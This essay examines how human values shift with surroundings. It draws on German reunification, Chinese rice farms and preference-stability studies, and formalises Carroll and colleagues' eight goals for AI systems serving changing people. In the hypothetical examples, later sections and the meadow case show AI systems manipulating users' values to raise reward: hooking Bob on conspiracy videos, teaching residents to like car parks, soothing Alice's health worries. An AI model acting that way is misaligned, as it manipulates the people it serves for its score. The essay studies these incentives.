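# When Human Values Change with Their Surroundings: Can a System That Shapes Those Surroundings Claim to Satisfy Them?

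## Changing values and a machine told to satisfy them

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. Engineers usually collect evidence of what people want, turn it into a measure of success, and train a system to score well on that measure. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that this method treats people's wants as static. But wants change over time, and natural experiments in Germany and China suggest that a change in surroundings can be enough to alter them.

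A powerful AI system would shape many of those surroundings, including what people read, what work they do, and what gets built on their street. If its task is to satisfy human values, it can change the world to match those values or change the values so that the world satisfies them. People end up satisfied either way, but it is hard to say whether both count as success.

### Terms for people and terms for machines

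A preference is a person's ranking of some options over others at a given time, such as tea over coffee this morning. A value is a more general and lasting standard by which a person forms and judges preferences. According to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), two of the main features of values are that they reach beyond specific actions and situations and that people use them as criteria. The European Social Survey (2023), which asks people in many countries about their values, gives honesty and obedience as examples. Either can matter at work, at school, in sport, in politics or among strangers, so both are much broader than an opinion about one particular car park.

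A person can therefore keep a value and change many preferences. Sometimes the standard itself moves, and if better information or reasoning does not explain the movement, the change is value drift. As an illustration, take a woman who joins a firm where everyone stays late, and who after some years thinks less of people who leave at five. Nobody gave her an argument, and she learnt nothing new about work. The term carries no verdict, since drift can also make a person kinder. (Researchers use the same phrase for a machine whose own goals shift, which is a separate problem.)

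On the machine's side, a reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, used to stand for what a person wants. A policy is the system's rule for choosing an action in each situation. The horizon is the number of future steps the system takes into account when it chooses. Carroll and colleagues start from the standard objective, which combines all of these:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

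At step *t* the world is in state *s<sub>t</sub>*, the system takes action *a<sub>t</sub>*, and the world moves to the next state. The reward function *R* assigns that step a number. The sum runs over *H* steps, the horizon, and 𝔼 is the average over the possible random outcomes. Training looks for the policy π with the highest average total.

This formula uses a single reward function, *R*, that does not change over time. That causes no problem as long as the person would give the same event the same number at the beginning and at the end. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption by giving the person a separate reward function for each state of mind, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The system's action then helps determine both the person's next state of mind and the next state of the world. The same event can now have different numbers in different states of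 mind, so somebody has to decide which one to use.

### Four changes that look the same from outside

Suppose a resident tells a planning system in March that she wants a meadow and in June that she wants a car park. The system has recorded both answers but not why they differ.

A person's preference may change because she has learnt a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who hopes to win a trip to Florida. If she hears that the weather there will be bad, the trip appeals to her less, although her idea of a good holiday hasn't changed.

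Or she may have changed her means while her aim stayed the same. Someone who believes that fluoride prevents cavities will prefer fluoride toothpaste, and may give it up if she stops believing this, though she still wants healthy teeth. People can also change their means because a price rises or a bus route closes.

A change of value is more fundamental. The encyclopedia's closest example is a person who grows tired of one brand of mustard and starts to prefer another, though not because of anything they learned about mustard. Mustard is a matter of taste, but a standard can change in the same way. Our resident may have judged a neighbourhood by its quiet and its trees, and may now judge it by convenience.

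Finally, she may just have answered inconsistently. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often people do this when deciding who should get a kidney. Participants compared pairs of hypothetical patients, described by features such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children, and chose which patient should get the only one available. Each session had 60 pairs. The same six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that participants would not recognise them. Within two weeks, the 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to the repeated pairs about 6 to 20 percent of the time, and did so more often when the pair was harder.

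Carelessness does not explain all of that. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and found that the models for the same person agreed less as the time between sessions grew. Random slips would produce the same amount of disagreement whatever the gap. Some participants seem to have moved to simpler rules that used fewer of the patients' features, while others varied without any pattern. Because the study covered only two weeks of hypothetical cases, it cannot show whether anyone's lasting values changed. It does show that a system that treated every reversal as a new value would often be responding to random variation.

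An older dispute concerns whether the deeper kind of change happens at all. In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that stable preferences, together with changing prices and incomes, can explain addiction, fashion and the effects of advertising. On their account, a man who gives up shoulder pads still wants social distinction, and only the garment that provides it has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several arguments against this. Models of habit and parental influence explain a good deal of behaviour by treating preferences as changeable. People also notice their own tastes changing as they grow up, and it would be odd to claim that only their beliefs about the activities had changed. Self-restraint also makes little sense unless a person can expect and plan for a change in what motivates her.

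The Stigler and Becker strategy is also too easy to apply, because one can always suppose that some deeper, more abstract want, such as pleasure, stayed the same. A system that had talked a whole town into new values could use the same defence and claim that it had only shown people a better way to get the pleasure they had always wanted.

The four changes call for different treatment. A system should respond promptly to a new fact or a new means, provided the belief behind it is true. It should handle noise by averaging or by asking again. How it should respond to a changed value is much less clear. Current methods mostly do not separate these changes. Carroll and colleagues note that techniques for learning what people want also pick up biases, passing urges and mistaken beliefs, so a weak chess player can look like someone who is trying to lose. They think that a change of belief, or having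 just eaten breakfast, should generally not count as a change in a person's reward function. But leaving such things out requires telling them apart from preferences, which is very hard. Even if a system models beliefs separately, its designers still have to choose its goal, because it might raise its score by making a person's beliefs worse.

### Two readings of one instruction

The instruction "Do what humans want" is ambiguous even when no computer is involved. Suppose a man moves abroad and leaves a standing order with a baker to take his mother her favourite cake every Friday. Her favourite is lemon when he places the order, but a year later she prefers almond.

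If "her favourite cake" meant lemon cake, the baker should keep delivering lemon. Philosophers call this the *de re* reading, meaning "about the thing". If it meant whichever cake is her favourite each Friday, the baker should now deliver almond. This is the *de dicto* reading, meaning "about what is said". For an AI system, the first reading corresponds to a static goal, which is tied to what people valued at one chosen moment, and the second to a dynamic goal, which is to satisfy whatever people value at the time.

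The son almost certainly meant the second. The case for dynamic goals in AI is similar: people who later come to count psychological injury as harm would not want a system that still worked from their earlier, narrower idea of it. But some people want the static reading. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Her first instruction was meant to bind her later self. A purely dynamic assistant would make such attempts pointless, while a purely static one would ignore an adult's decision about what to eat.

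A dynamic goal keeps the same wording while its content changes. This explains how a system can have the same goal for fifty years while doing quite different things, but it leaves open how the content comes to change. Suppose the baker has carrot cake left over every Friday and praises it on every visit until the mother likes carrot best. When he delivers carrot cake from then on, he is following the order exactly.

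The second half of Alice's story follows the same pattern. Training rewarded her assistant for her future satisfaction, and the assistant learnt that soothing her worries about her health brought more reward than urging her to eat well. So it soothes her, she eats badly without guilt, and she ends up truly satisfied, though at the start she would have found this outcome horrifying.

With a static goal, the system gains nothing by praising carrot cake to someone who wanted lemon, because carrot cake still doesn't meet the goal. But a static goal can give the system a reason to keep people from changing their minds, since those who do may get in its way while it still serves their old wishes.

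### The meadow and the car park

In a hypothetical example, ten residents live beside a car park, and all ten would prefer a meadow. Two are content anyway, but the other eight are not. A system must make as many residents content as it can. Its score is the number of content residents, currently two.

The system could build the meadow, and then ten people would be content. It could also leave the asphalt alone and teach the eight discontented residents to like car parks. If the teaching works, ten people are content and the satisfaction score is the same as if the system had built the meadow.

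So far the system has no reason to choose one over the other, but a small difference in time or cost would be enough to decide it. Suppose building takes two months, during which nobody is content, and the lessons take one month, which nobody enjoys. If the system adds up its monthly scores over six months, the totals depend on which wishes it counts.

| | Wishes of each month | Wishes at the start |
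|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 12 | 12 |
| Build the meadow | 40 | 40 |
| Give the lessons | 50 | 10 |

With the dynamic goal (middle column), the lessons score highest at every horizon of two months or more, and the meadow stays ten points behind however much further ahead the system looks. A system that looks only one month ahead would leave the residents alone, but it would also build nothing for them. With the static goal (right-hand column), the meadow scores highest at every horizon of three months or more.

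Whether that favors static goals depends on what happens next. Suppose that two years later several residents want to park near their doors because they have trouble walking, not because anyone taught them to want it. A system still working from the original wishes would keep the meadow against the current wishes of the people it was supposed to serve.

We could ask the eight residents who took the lessons whether they approve of having had them, and all eight might say yes. People do sincerely endorse an education they once resisted, so their approval has some value. But it doesn't show whether they were educated or manipulated, because successful manipulation would produce the same eight answers. The residents' wishes determine the system's score, the score guides the system's actions, and those actions change the wishes. Formal models of learning systems describe this loop precisely.

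Theories of welfare do not settle the matter quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes accounts on which a person is better off the more of her wishes come true from accounts on which her welfare depends on a state of mind such as happiness. After the lessons, the residents do well on both kinds of account. Under an account based on material conditions, it would matter that one town has grass and the other has asphalt, but what the residents themselves think would matter less.

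The philosopher Christoph Fehige replies more directly to manufactured satisfaction. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes him: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences." In his view, a frustrated preference is bad, and a satisfied one is no better than not having the preference. The residents' new fondness for car parks would then not count in the system's favor. But the lessons also ended eight frustrated wishes for a meadow, which looks like a gain by Fehige's standard. Anyone who denies this must hold that a wish still counts as frustrated after somebody has talked the person out of it, and must then choose again between earlier and later wishes.

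Any claim that a system has satisfied human values therefore leaves open whose values they are, when people held them, and under whose influence people formed them. The count included ten residents but left out the people who drive in to park and the children who will grow up next to whatever is there. The lessons earn fifty points when judged by the residents' wishes in each month, but only ten when judged by their wishes at the start. After the lessons, eight of the ten satisfied residents like the car park because of the system, whose score depends on their liking it.

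## Divided Germany and China's rice farms: surroundings that changed values

Governments shaped their citizens' surroundings long before AI systems could. They decide what children learn at school and who pays when someone falls ill, and their citizens may come to want what the government already provides. To find out whether this happens, a researcher needs two similar groups who lived in different surroundings for reasons unrelated to their own wishes. Germany after 1945 and a pair of state farms in north-western China both come fairly close to this.

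### Forty-five years under a different state

The Allies set the border between East and West Germany through bargaining and according to where their armies stood. East Germans then lived under a communist government that kept incomes nearly level and intervened heavily in the economy. In October 1990 the East adopted the western system almost at once. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, used this history to ask whether a regime changes what people want from the state.

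Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln used a German household survey that follows the same people every year. In 1997 and 2002, respondents said who should be responsible for financial security in five situations: unemployment, illness, old age, raising a family and needing care. The researchers counted "only the state" and "mostly the state" as support for the state. In 1997, seven years after reunification, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely to give one of those answers than West Germans of similar age, income, education and occupation.

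Living under an intrusive state might have turned people against it and produced the opposite result. But the survey questions were about benefits and pensions, and someone who detests a dictatorship can still want the state to pay for her mother's care.

Self-interest explains some of the gap, because the East was poorer and its people had more to gain from redistribution. Controlling for a household's own chance of receiving benefits hardly changed the gap, but public money sent to the eastern states explained about a fourth of it. (The share is about a third in NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, which summarizes an earlier version of the paper.) Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln attribute the rest to communism's effect on preferences.

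The survey is stronger evidence of a change in preferences than of a change in the values behind them. East Germans were more likely than West Germans to agree that social conditions determine what is possible in a person's life. Someone who believes this has a reason to want more state support, even if she has the same standard of fairness as a West German. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found evidence that both this belief and being used to a large state help explain East Germans' preference for state support.

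Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, dispute the comparison. They show that East and West already differed on many social and economic measures before the war, and that the war and the occupying forces affected the two sides differently. A fifth of the eastern population also fled west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and they were not a random sample. If people who disliked state provision were more likely to leave, easterners would have favoured it more than westerners in 1990 even if communism had changed nobody's mind.

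Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found a larger gap among older people, who had spent longer under communism. This looks like an effect of exposure, but selective flight could also produce it, because people born after 1961 never had the chance to leave before the Wall. However, East Germans who answered in both 1997 and 2002 also moved towards western answers, and such changes of mind account for about two-thirds of the narrowing between those years. The remaining third came from older people dying and younger ones reaching adulthood. Flight in the 1950s cannot explain why someone who stayed gave a different answer in 2002 than in 1997. Selective flight therefore casts doubt on how much communism changed people, but much less on the evidence that they changed again after it ended.

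The speed of convergence is less certain. The gap shrank by 2.3 to 6.9 points in those five years. At that rate, it would have closed between 20 and 40 years after reunification. But when the survey repeated the question in 2017, convergence had slowed sharply. People who had answered all three times showed no significant further convergence after 2002, and most of the later narrowing came from younger generations replacing older ones. On support during illness, East Germans were still 9.8 points more likely to favour the state, and at the 2002–2017 pace that gap would take almost another century to close. West Germans had meanwhile become more likely to favour the state.

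### Do values settle in youth?

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people's basic values mostly reflect the conditions in which they grew up and change little afterwards. If so, a society's values would change mainly as one generation replaces another, and whoever shaped the conditions of childhood would have the most lasting influence on those values.

The German birth cohorts support this only in part. Among people born after 1975, who spent only childhood and early adolescence in the communist East, the gap with West Germans of the same age was between 3 and 11 points. Among those born in 1930 or earlier, who were at least about fifteen when the war ended, it was between 21 and 49 points. If youth were decisive, communism should have affected this older group less than it affected people who grew up under it, yet their gap was far larger than the youngest group's. Decades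 of adult life under the regime seem to have mattered a good deal, although selective flight may have inflated the figures for older people.

Other results fit Inglehart's view better. The slowdown after 2002 is what one would expect if adults had largely stopped changing. Germans born in the 1990s, who never lived under communism, were more likely to favour the state on some of the questions if they had an eastern parent. Once parentage was taken into account, being born in an eastern state made no measurable difference. This suggests that parents passed on the preference their surroundings had produced, and that it can last after those surroundings are gone.

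A difference between age groups may come from growing older or from having lived through particular events, a well-known problem that the psychologists Bardi and Goodwin point out in *The Dual Route to Value Change*. Older West Germans were less favourable to the state than younger ones, while older East Germans were more favourable, so ageing alone can't explain these differences.

### Two farms on the Yellow River

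A communist state had obvious reasons to teach people to approve of state provision. In Ningxia, in north-western China, the relevant difference was which crop people grew, and nobody chose the crop to change their values.

Paddy rice needs shared irrigation and about twice as much labour as wheat, so rice farmers depend heavily on their neighbours. According to the "rice theory" of culture, this makes rice-growing communities more collectivistic, meaning roughly that people think of themselves more as members of a group. *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic* (Talhelm and Dong, 2024) tested the theory on two state farms 56 kilometres apart. The government founded them in 1955 and 1956, and they have similar temperatures, rainfall and acreage. But most of one farm's land lies 50 to 100 metres above the Yellow River. Irrigating it would cost too much, so that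 farm grows wheat and the other grows rice.

The government sent ordinary citizens, military veterans and educated city youths to both farms, and Talhelm and Dong found no sign that officials matched people to crops. When the rice-growing province of Zhejiang sent many young people to Ningxia in 1960, officials split them almost equally between the two farms instead of putting them all on the rice farm. Neither site had much of a farming tradition, since one had been an uninhabited wetland and the other was mostly poor desert soil. The farms also belonged to the same state group and let families start keeping their own profits within months of each other.

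Talhelm and Dong gave 234 farmers three tasks. In one, the farmers drew circles for themselves and for their family or friends, and the researchers checked whether they drew their own circle larger. In another, they imagined a business deal with a friend or a stranger who turned out to be honest or dishonest, and decided how much to reward or punish that person. In the last, they chose which two of three things belong together, such as whether a rabbit goes with a carrot (which it eats) or a cat (another animal).

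Rice farmers inflated their own circle less when drawing their family, favoured the friend more, and more often chose pairs like the rabbit and the carrot. The effects were small. The relationship between farm and score ranged from 0.15 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), so the farm someone came from explains only about 2 or 3 percent of the variation between people. Still, the difference in the family drawings was about two-thirds as large as the difference earlier researchers had found between Britain and Japan. The drawings of friends showed no significant difference.

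Of the three tasks, the business deal comes closest to measuring a value. Pairing a rabbit with a carrot is a habit of thought and is weak evidence of what anyone considers important. The biggest difference in the business task was that rice farmers punished the dishonest stranger more harshly. Talhelm and Dong call the trait "loyalty/nepotism", a label that doesn't settle whether it is admirable.

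The study's main weakness is that it compares only two farms. Testing more farmers would not help much, because any other lasting difference between the two places could look like an effect of rice. No one tested the first settlers when they arrived, either. The farmers in the study were 46 to 48 years old on average, so most were probably born after the farms opened. The study is therefore better evidence that two communities can diverge within a generation than that changing crops alters an adult's values.

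Because of water shortages, the rice farm has moved about a third of its farmers to dryland crops each year since 2000, in rotation. Talhelm and Dong found that farmers who had grown less rice that season, or none, were no less collectivistic, so the community seems to matter more than a person's own recent work. In *Is Rice Farming Still Shaping The Way People Think?*, Talhelm suggests that such differences survive through teaching, the structure of relationships and the wish to fit in. He also reports that newcomers' style of thought became more correlated with locals' over time.

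### Changing with and without thinking about it

Bardi and Goodwin propose a model in which surroundings can change what a person considers important by two routes. They assume that values are usually stable, because people better remember events that fit their values and rarely examine the values themselves, so something in the environment has to start the change.

On the automatic route, a cue brings a value to mind without the person noticing. Bardi and Goodwin imagine a woman who has just moved from a collectivistic country to an individualistic one. Her flatmate invites her to a spa in the local language, which she associates with individualistic values, so she thinks of enjoying herself before she thinks of the cost. One invitation will probably have no lasting effect, but she hears the language every day, and enough repetition can make the new value central to her.

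In an experiment by Gardner and colleagues, which Bardi and Goodwin cite, American and Chinese participants did a task that made them think in terms of "I" or "we", and read a story about a decision based on achievement or on family duty. Those given the "I" version then rated individualistic values higher, and those given the "we" version rated collectivistic values higher. This shows that a cue can shift people's ratings for a short time, but not that years of such cues produce a lasting change, which is how the model would explain the findings from the farms.

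The effortful route begins when something makes people question a value and think about it. Maio and Olson found that asking people for the reasons behind their values could change those values, though later experiments found no change where people already had good arguments for them. Because people on this route know that someone is challenging them, they can resist, so Bardi and Goodwin doubt that direct persuasion causes most value change. Lasting change on this route, too, usually takes repeated challenges, though they say one long discussion may sometimes be enough.

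Life on a rice farm fits the automatic route well, since nobody has to argue for cooperation when the harvest depends on shared water. In East Germany, values could have changed by either route. The state taught its ideology in schools and on television, and people also got used to the state providing for them. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln name both as possible causes, but their data do not separate them.

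A change through the automatic route is value drift, but whether a change through the effortful route is also drift depends on how good the reasons were. The automatic route also gives a person no obvious moment to object. Anyone who controls enough of her daily surroundings could use it, possibly including the operator of a recommender feed or a chatbot.

### Telling a changed mind from a careless answer

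The German and Chinese studies compare averages over large groups, where random errors mostly cancel out, but a system that serves one person has only that person's answers. Participants in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues sometimes changed their answers when they saw the same case again, and a system would need a way to distinguish meaningful changes from random errors.

Keswani and colleagues separated two kinds of instability. Response instability is how often a person departs from her usual answer to the same pair of patients. Model instability is change in the rule behind her answers. A statistical model of each session represents that rule as a weight on each feature of the patients. To measure model instability, they applied a person's models from two sessions to 10,000 new random pairs and checked how often the predictions agreed, beyond chance.

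A participant can waver over close cases while weighing the features the same way every time, or give steady answers to the six repeated pairs while the weights behind them shift. Dividing the participants at the median on both answer consistency and weight stability gave four groups.

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on the features they considered most important |
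| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Started with more features, then simplified in a similar way |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Kept using many features, but changed their weights considerably |

These labels are relative, because a split at the median puts about half of the participants on the less stable side no matter how consistent they all are. The two measures also overlap, because careless answers produce unreliable models. We therefore can't conclude from the labels that 153 people changed their moral views within two weeks.

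A system trained on the answers should treat the groups differently. If a person's answers vary but the model stays the same, the person is most likely undecided about close cases, so it makes sense to pool old and new answers. If the model changes but the answers don't, the person may be developing a new rule, which would favour giving recent answers more weight. But Keswani and colleagues point out that people who simplify their rule may just be tired. They may equally have worked out what matters to them, in which case their later answers are the better guide. If both the answers and the model are unstable, the person may not have a settled view yet, and the system should probably ask more questions before acting on any of the answers.

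A system that favours recent answers will follow the random variation in an indecisive person's choices, while one that averages all answers will hold a person to views she has given up. Keswani and colleagues also measured how well several kinds of AI model predicted people's choices. For one kind, trained separately on each participant, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the group that was unstable on both measures than in the group that was stable on both. For the unstable group, errors also grew with the number of questions since training, and the increase was significant in three of four tests. Keswani and colleagues could not tell from choices alone why a person had changed, so they recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

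### Asking people how much they will change

People may underestimate how much their values will change, so a designer who asks them in advance has reason to doubt their answers. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The end of history illusion*, measured the personalities, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, and asked them how much they had changed in the past ten years, how much they would change in the next ten, or both. At every age, people believed that they had changed a lot but would change relatively little. These beliefs are hard to reconcile, since the forty-year-olds who reported a lot of change would probably have predicted little when they were thirty.

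However, the mistake might be in the memories. Jarrett (2013), in *"The End of History Illusion" Illusion*, objects that the studies rely on what participants remembered about their earlier selves, and that measuring actual change would have been more convincing. If people exaggerate how different they used to be, their forecasts could be accurate and the same gap would still appear.

The writer David Berreby reports a different objection from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, that a person may expect to change in general without expecting any particular change. Suppose she thinks each of five tastes has a 30 percent chance of changing in the next decade, independently of the others. She should say of each one that it will probably stay the same. Yet the chance that at least one will change is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 83 percent. She could therefore reasonably answer "no change" five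 times without thinking that she has stopped changing. Berreby adds that only one of the studies, on personality, compared equivalent things.

These objections weaken the evidence about values in particular, but they don't show that people predict their future values well. Ellenberg's point also creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to give a machine a static goal, because even a person who correctly expects to change cannot tell the designer which of her present values to leave out.

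## Bob and the conspiracy videos: eight ways to serve a changing person

A designer who knew every value a person could come to hold, and what would bring each one about, would still have to decide which of those values the system should serve. Carroll and colleagues model this decision mathematically and compare eight goals the designer might choose. They assume she has this complete knowledge, so any remaining difficulty must come from the changing values themselves. Each goal either rewards the system, in some cases, for changing people in ways that look wrong, or allows it to do very little.

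### Bob's two sets of values

Engineers call a task of the standard kind, with one fixed reward function, a Markov decision process, or MDP. Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind and call the result a dynamic reward MDP. It has five parts:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

*S* is the set of states of the world and *A* is the set of actions. Θ is the set of states of mind the person could reach, and θ is any one of them. *T* gives the probability of each next state of the world and state of mind, given the current ones and the action. *R<sub>θ</sub>* is the reward function for θ.

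A person can also judge events that would happen while she is in a different state of mind. For example, she can say today what she thinks of a future in which she is happily deceived.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy videos or do nothing. The videos turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his original state as soon as the system does nothing for a step. The original Bob rates each step with videos at −100, and the influenced Bob rates it at +100. For steps without videos, we can borrow the ratings from another example that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical, which gives 10 for the original Bob and −100 for the influenced one.

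The original Bob wants the system never to show him the videos, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist by then. The influenced Bob wants it always to show them, even if he has stopped believing. No policy is best for both. Carroll and colleagues call this normative ambiguity. Write *EU<sub>θ</sub>*(π) for the expected total that policy π earns when θ judges every step. A problem is normatively ambiguous if

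$$\text{for every } \pi \text{ there are } \theta \text{ and } \pi' \text{ with } \; EU_{\theta}(\pi') > EU_{\theta}(\pi)$$

In words, whichever policy the designer picks, the person could reach a state of mind in which she would rate some other policy higher. If a single policy came out best in every state of mind, the designer could simply use it, and it wouldn't matter much that the person's values change. With Bob she has to choose a judge. Over three steps, starting from his original values, the totals are:

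| Whose values judge each step | Videos at every step | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at that step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
| Bob's at the end | 300 | 30 |
| Bob's at the start | −300 | 30 |

The top row uses the dynamic goal from the car park example, where the lessons scored higher for the same reason. Over *H* steps, the videos earn 100(*H* − 2) and doing nothing earns 10*H*, so the videos score higher at any horizon of three steps or more. If Bob's final values are used to judge every step, even the first exposure counts as a gain, so the videos score higher at a horizon of just one step.

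Only the static goal, in the bottom row, protects Bob, and only because he started out with his original values. Suppose he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns what he wants. By those values, three steps of videos score 300 and three steps without them score −300. Left alone, Bob would recover after one step, but the system scores higher by preventing this. If he recovered by chance, the highest-scoring policy would be to make him a conspiracy theorist again. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because as long as the videos continue he will sincerely say that he wants more of them.

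A defender of the dynamic goal could accept the result for the original Bob. If he loses 100 points once and gains 100 at every later step, perhaps the system should show him the videos. This argument assumes that we can add up a person's well-being over time and that a point means the same to Bob before and after the change. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions.

In another example, the result depends on comparing points across states of mind. A person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in her original state. Once influenced, she rates inaction at 25 and influence at 20. In both states she would rather the system did nothing, and by the same margin. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15 points, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A system that maximizes total points therefore acts against a preference she never gives up, just because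 she uses bigger numbers after the change.

Carroll and colleagues argue against making the original Bob's −100 grow with the number of steps to reflect a stronger objection over long horizons. The influenced Bob could then raise his own numbers, the original Bob could respond, and the increases would never end.

### Derek the poet

A system that serves a person's original values can still have a reason to change that person. A second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows this. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing to pursue it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life.

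The best policy by Derek's original values is to push him into poetry and keep encouraging him for as long as the system runs. He then rates each step of his life at −10. The policy would be the same if he rated each step at −1,000, because it ignores how he feels about poetry once he is a poet. A static goal can therefore lead to results that are arbitrarily bad by the person's current values.

Carroll and colleagues judge the policy undesirable, even though Derek said he would accept unhappiness and many people admire those who give up comfort for an ambition. They have a good reason, because the system does more than help Derek try what he most wants to do. Its endless encouragement keeps him at it after he has found out that he hates it.

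In an odder case, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one less than he aims for. This disappoints him slightly, so he rates his situation at −1. The system can frighten him about dehydration until he wants three units, and then he drinks two. By his original values, this result is perfect and scores 0. But Charlie is now worried about dehydration and wants three, so he rates the same two units at −5.

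So a system with a static goal has no reason to change people just to make them easier to please. But it still has a reason to change a person, even drastically, if that is the surest way to get what she first wanted.

### The eight goals

In the formulas, *r<sub>t</sub>*(θ) is the number that a person would give to step *t* if she were in state of mind θ, whether or not she is actually in that state at that step. Her states of mind at the start, at step *t* and at the end are θ<sub>0</sub>, θ<sub>*t*</sub> and θ<sub>*H*</sub>. The chance that she would have been in state of mind θ at step *t* if the system had done nothing is *p<sub>t</sub>*(θ). In every row except the last, the system maximises the average value of the formula.

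| Goal | Formula | Motive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ *r<sub>t</sub>*(θ<sub>*t*</sub>) | The person living through a moment should judge it | Rewards changing people so that they give higher numbers |
| Final reward | Σ *r<sub>t</sub>*(θ<sub>*H*</sub>) | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Σ *r<sub>t</sub>*(θ<sub>0</sub>) | If later values do not count, there seems no reason to influence them | Can lock in the first values, and can still change the person |
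| Natural shifts reward | Σ<sub>*t*</sub> Σ<sub>θ</sub> *p<sub>t</sub>*(θ) *r<sub>t</sub>*(θ) | Values should count as they would have developed without the system | Cannot aim at anything better than that development, and can still change the person |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ *r<sub>t</sub>*(θ<sub>*t*</sub>), using only policies that leave the development of values as it would have been | With influence ruled out, serving current values looks safe | Often permits only inaction or something close to it |
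| Myopic reward | *r<sub>t</sub>*(θ<sub>*t*</sub>), one step at a time | A system that ignores the future will not plan to change anyone | Some influence pays at once, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ *r<sub>t</sub>*(θ\*) | One state of mind, θ\*, is the right judge | Somebody must choose θ\*, and serving it can move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | A policy that every θ rates at least as high as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on | No possible self loses by its own standards | Often only inaction qualifies |

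When Bob starts from his original values, the system shows him the videos under real-time and final reward, but leaves him alone under initial reward, natural shifts reward and myopic reward. The results for Derek are almost the reverse. Under real-time reward, the system leaves him alone because he would be unhappy as a poet, while under initial, natural shifts and myopic reward it pushes him into poetry. Under final reward, the best policy is to motivate him until the last step and then stop. Presumably his old ambition then returns, and he judges the years of poetry by it.

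Only the constrained goal and ParetoUD leave both men alone whatever the designer chooses. Privileged reward gives either result, depending on her choice of θ\*. A designer could favour the unhappy poet for Derek and the original Bob for Bob, but then her own view of each case determines the result. The privileged reward row also covers proposals such as "extrapolated volition", which use a person's idealised wishes as the standard.

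Designers often pick one of these goals without noticing. Keswani and colleagues describe two common ways to train a system on people's comparisons of its answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first learns a model of what people prefer and then trains the system to score well on it, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the system without a separate model. Both methods assume that preferences are stable. But people's state of mind can affect their comparisons, and the training set-up determines who makes the comparisons and what state of mind they are in.

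According to Carroll and colleagues, a system that learns a person's wishes in advance and pursues them through long conversations comes closest to initial reward. If users rate each conversation when it ends, training comes closest to final reward. Ordinary RLHF can resemble final reward if we count each word fragment as a step, or myopic reward if we count each whole reply as one.

These matches depend on generous assumptions, such as that the system can tell from the situation what state of mind the person is in. If these fail, the learned reward function mixes the rewards of many people in different states of mind. It is then in effect a privileged reward whose θ\* nobody chose, and it may not correspond to any state of mind a real person could be in.

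### How far ahead the system looks

An influence incentive exists when every best policy for the stated goal changes people's values compared with doing nothing. Write ξ<sup>θ</sup> for the sequence of the person's states of mind over time, π\* for a best policy and π<sub>noop</sub> for the policy of doing nothing (a "no-op" in programming). Carroll and colleagues define the incentive like this:

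$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^{\theta} \mid \pi^{*}) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^{\theta} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every optimal } \pi^{*}$$

The left side is the distribution of value histories when the system follows a best policy, and the right side is the inaction baseline. The definition does not require the system to intend any influence. If a goal rewards only random behaviour, and that behaviour happens to unsettle people's values, this counts as an influence incentive, though earlier researchers would have called it an accidental side effect. The wider definition makes sense if we care about what happens to the person, since Bob is no better off when his conversion is a by-product.

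Does a longer horizon make influence more attractive? For real-time reward, Carroll and colleagues prove that it eventually does in a simple class of cases. The person has two possible states of mind, θ<sub>0</sub> and θ<sub>Δ</sub>, and nothing happens by chance. One particular action moves her from θ<sub>0</sub> to θ<sub>Δ</sub>, and she can't go back. Let *r̄* be the average real-time reward per step over an unlimited future. The condition is that some policy π satisfies

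$$\bar{r}(\pi, s'_{\Delta}, \theta_{\Delta}) \;-\; \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{\text{no influence}}} \bar{r}(\pi', s_0, \theta_0) \;>\; \epsilon$$

The first term is the long-run average that π achieves starting just after the change. The second is the best long-run average available to a system that never makes the change. If the first exceeds the second by more than some positive amount ε, then all the best policies influence the person whenever the horizon is long enough.

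The proof compares a one-time loss with a repeated gain. The system can reach the point where it can influence her in a limited number of steps, and any loss along the way is finite. After that, the influencing policy gains on average over ε more per step than any policy that leaves her alone. Given enough steps, the total gain exceeds the initial loss.

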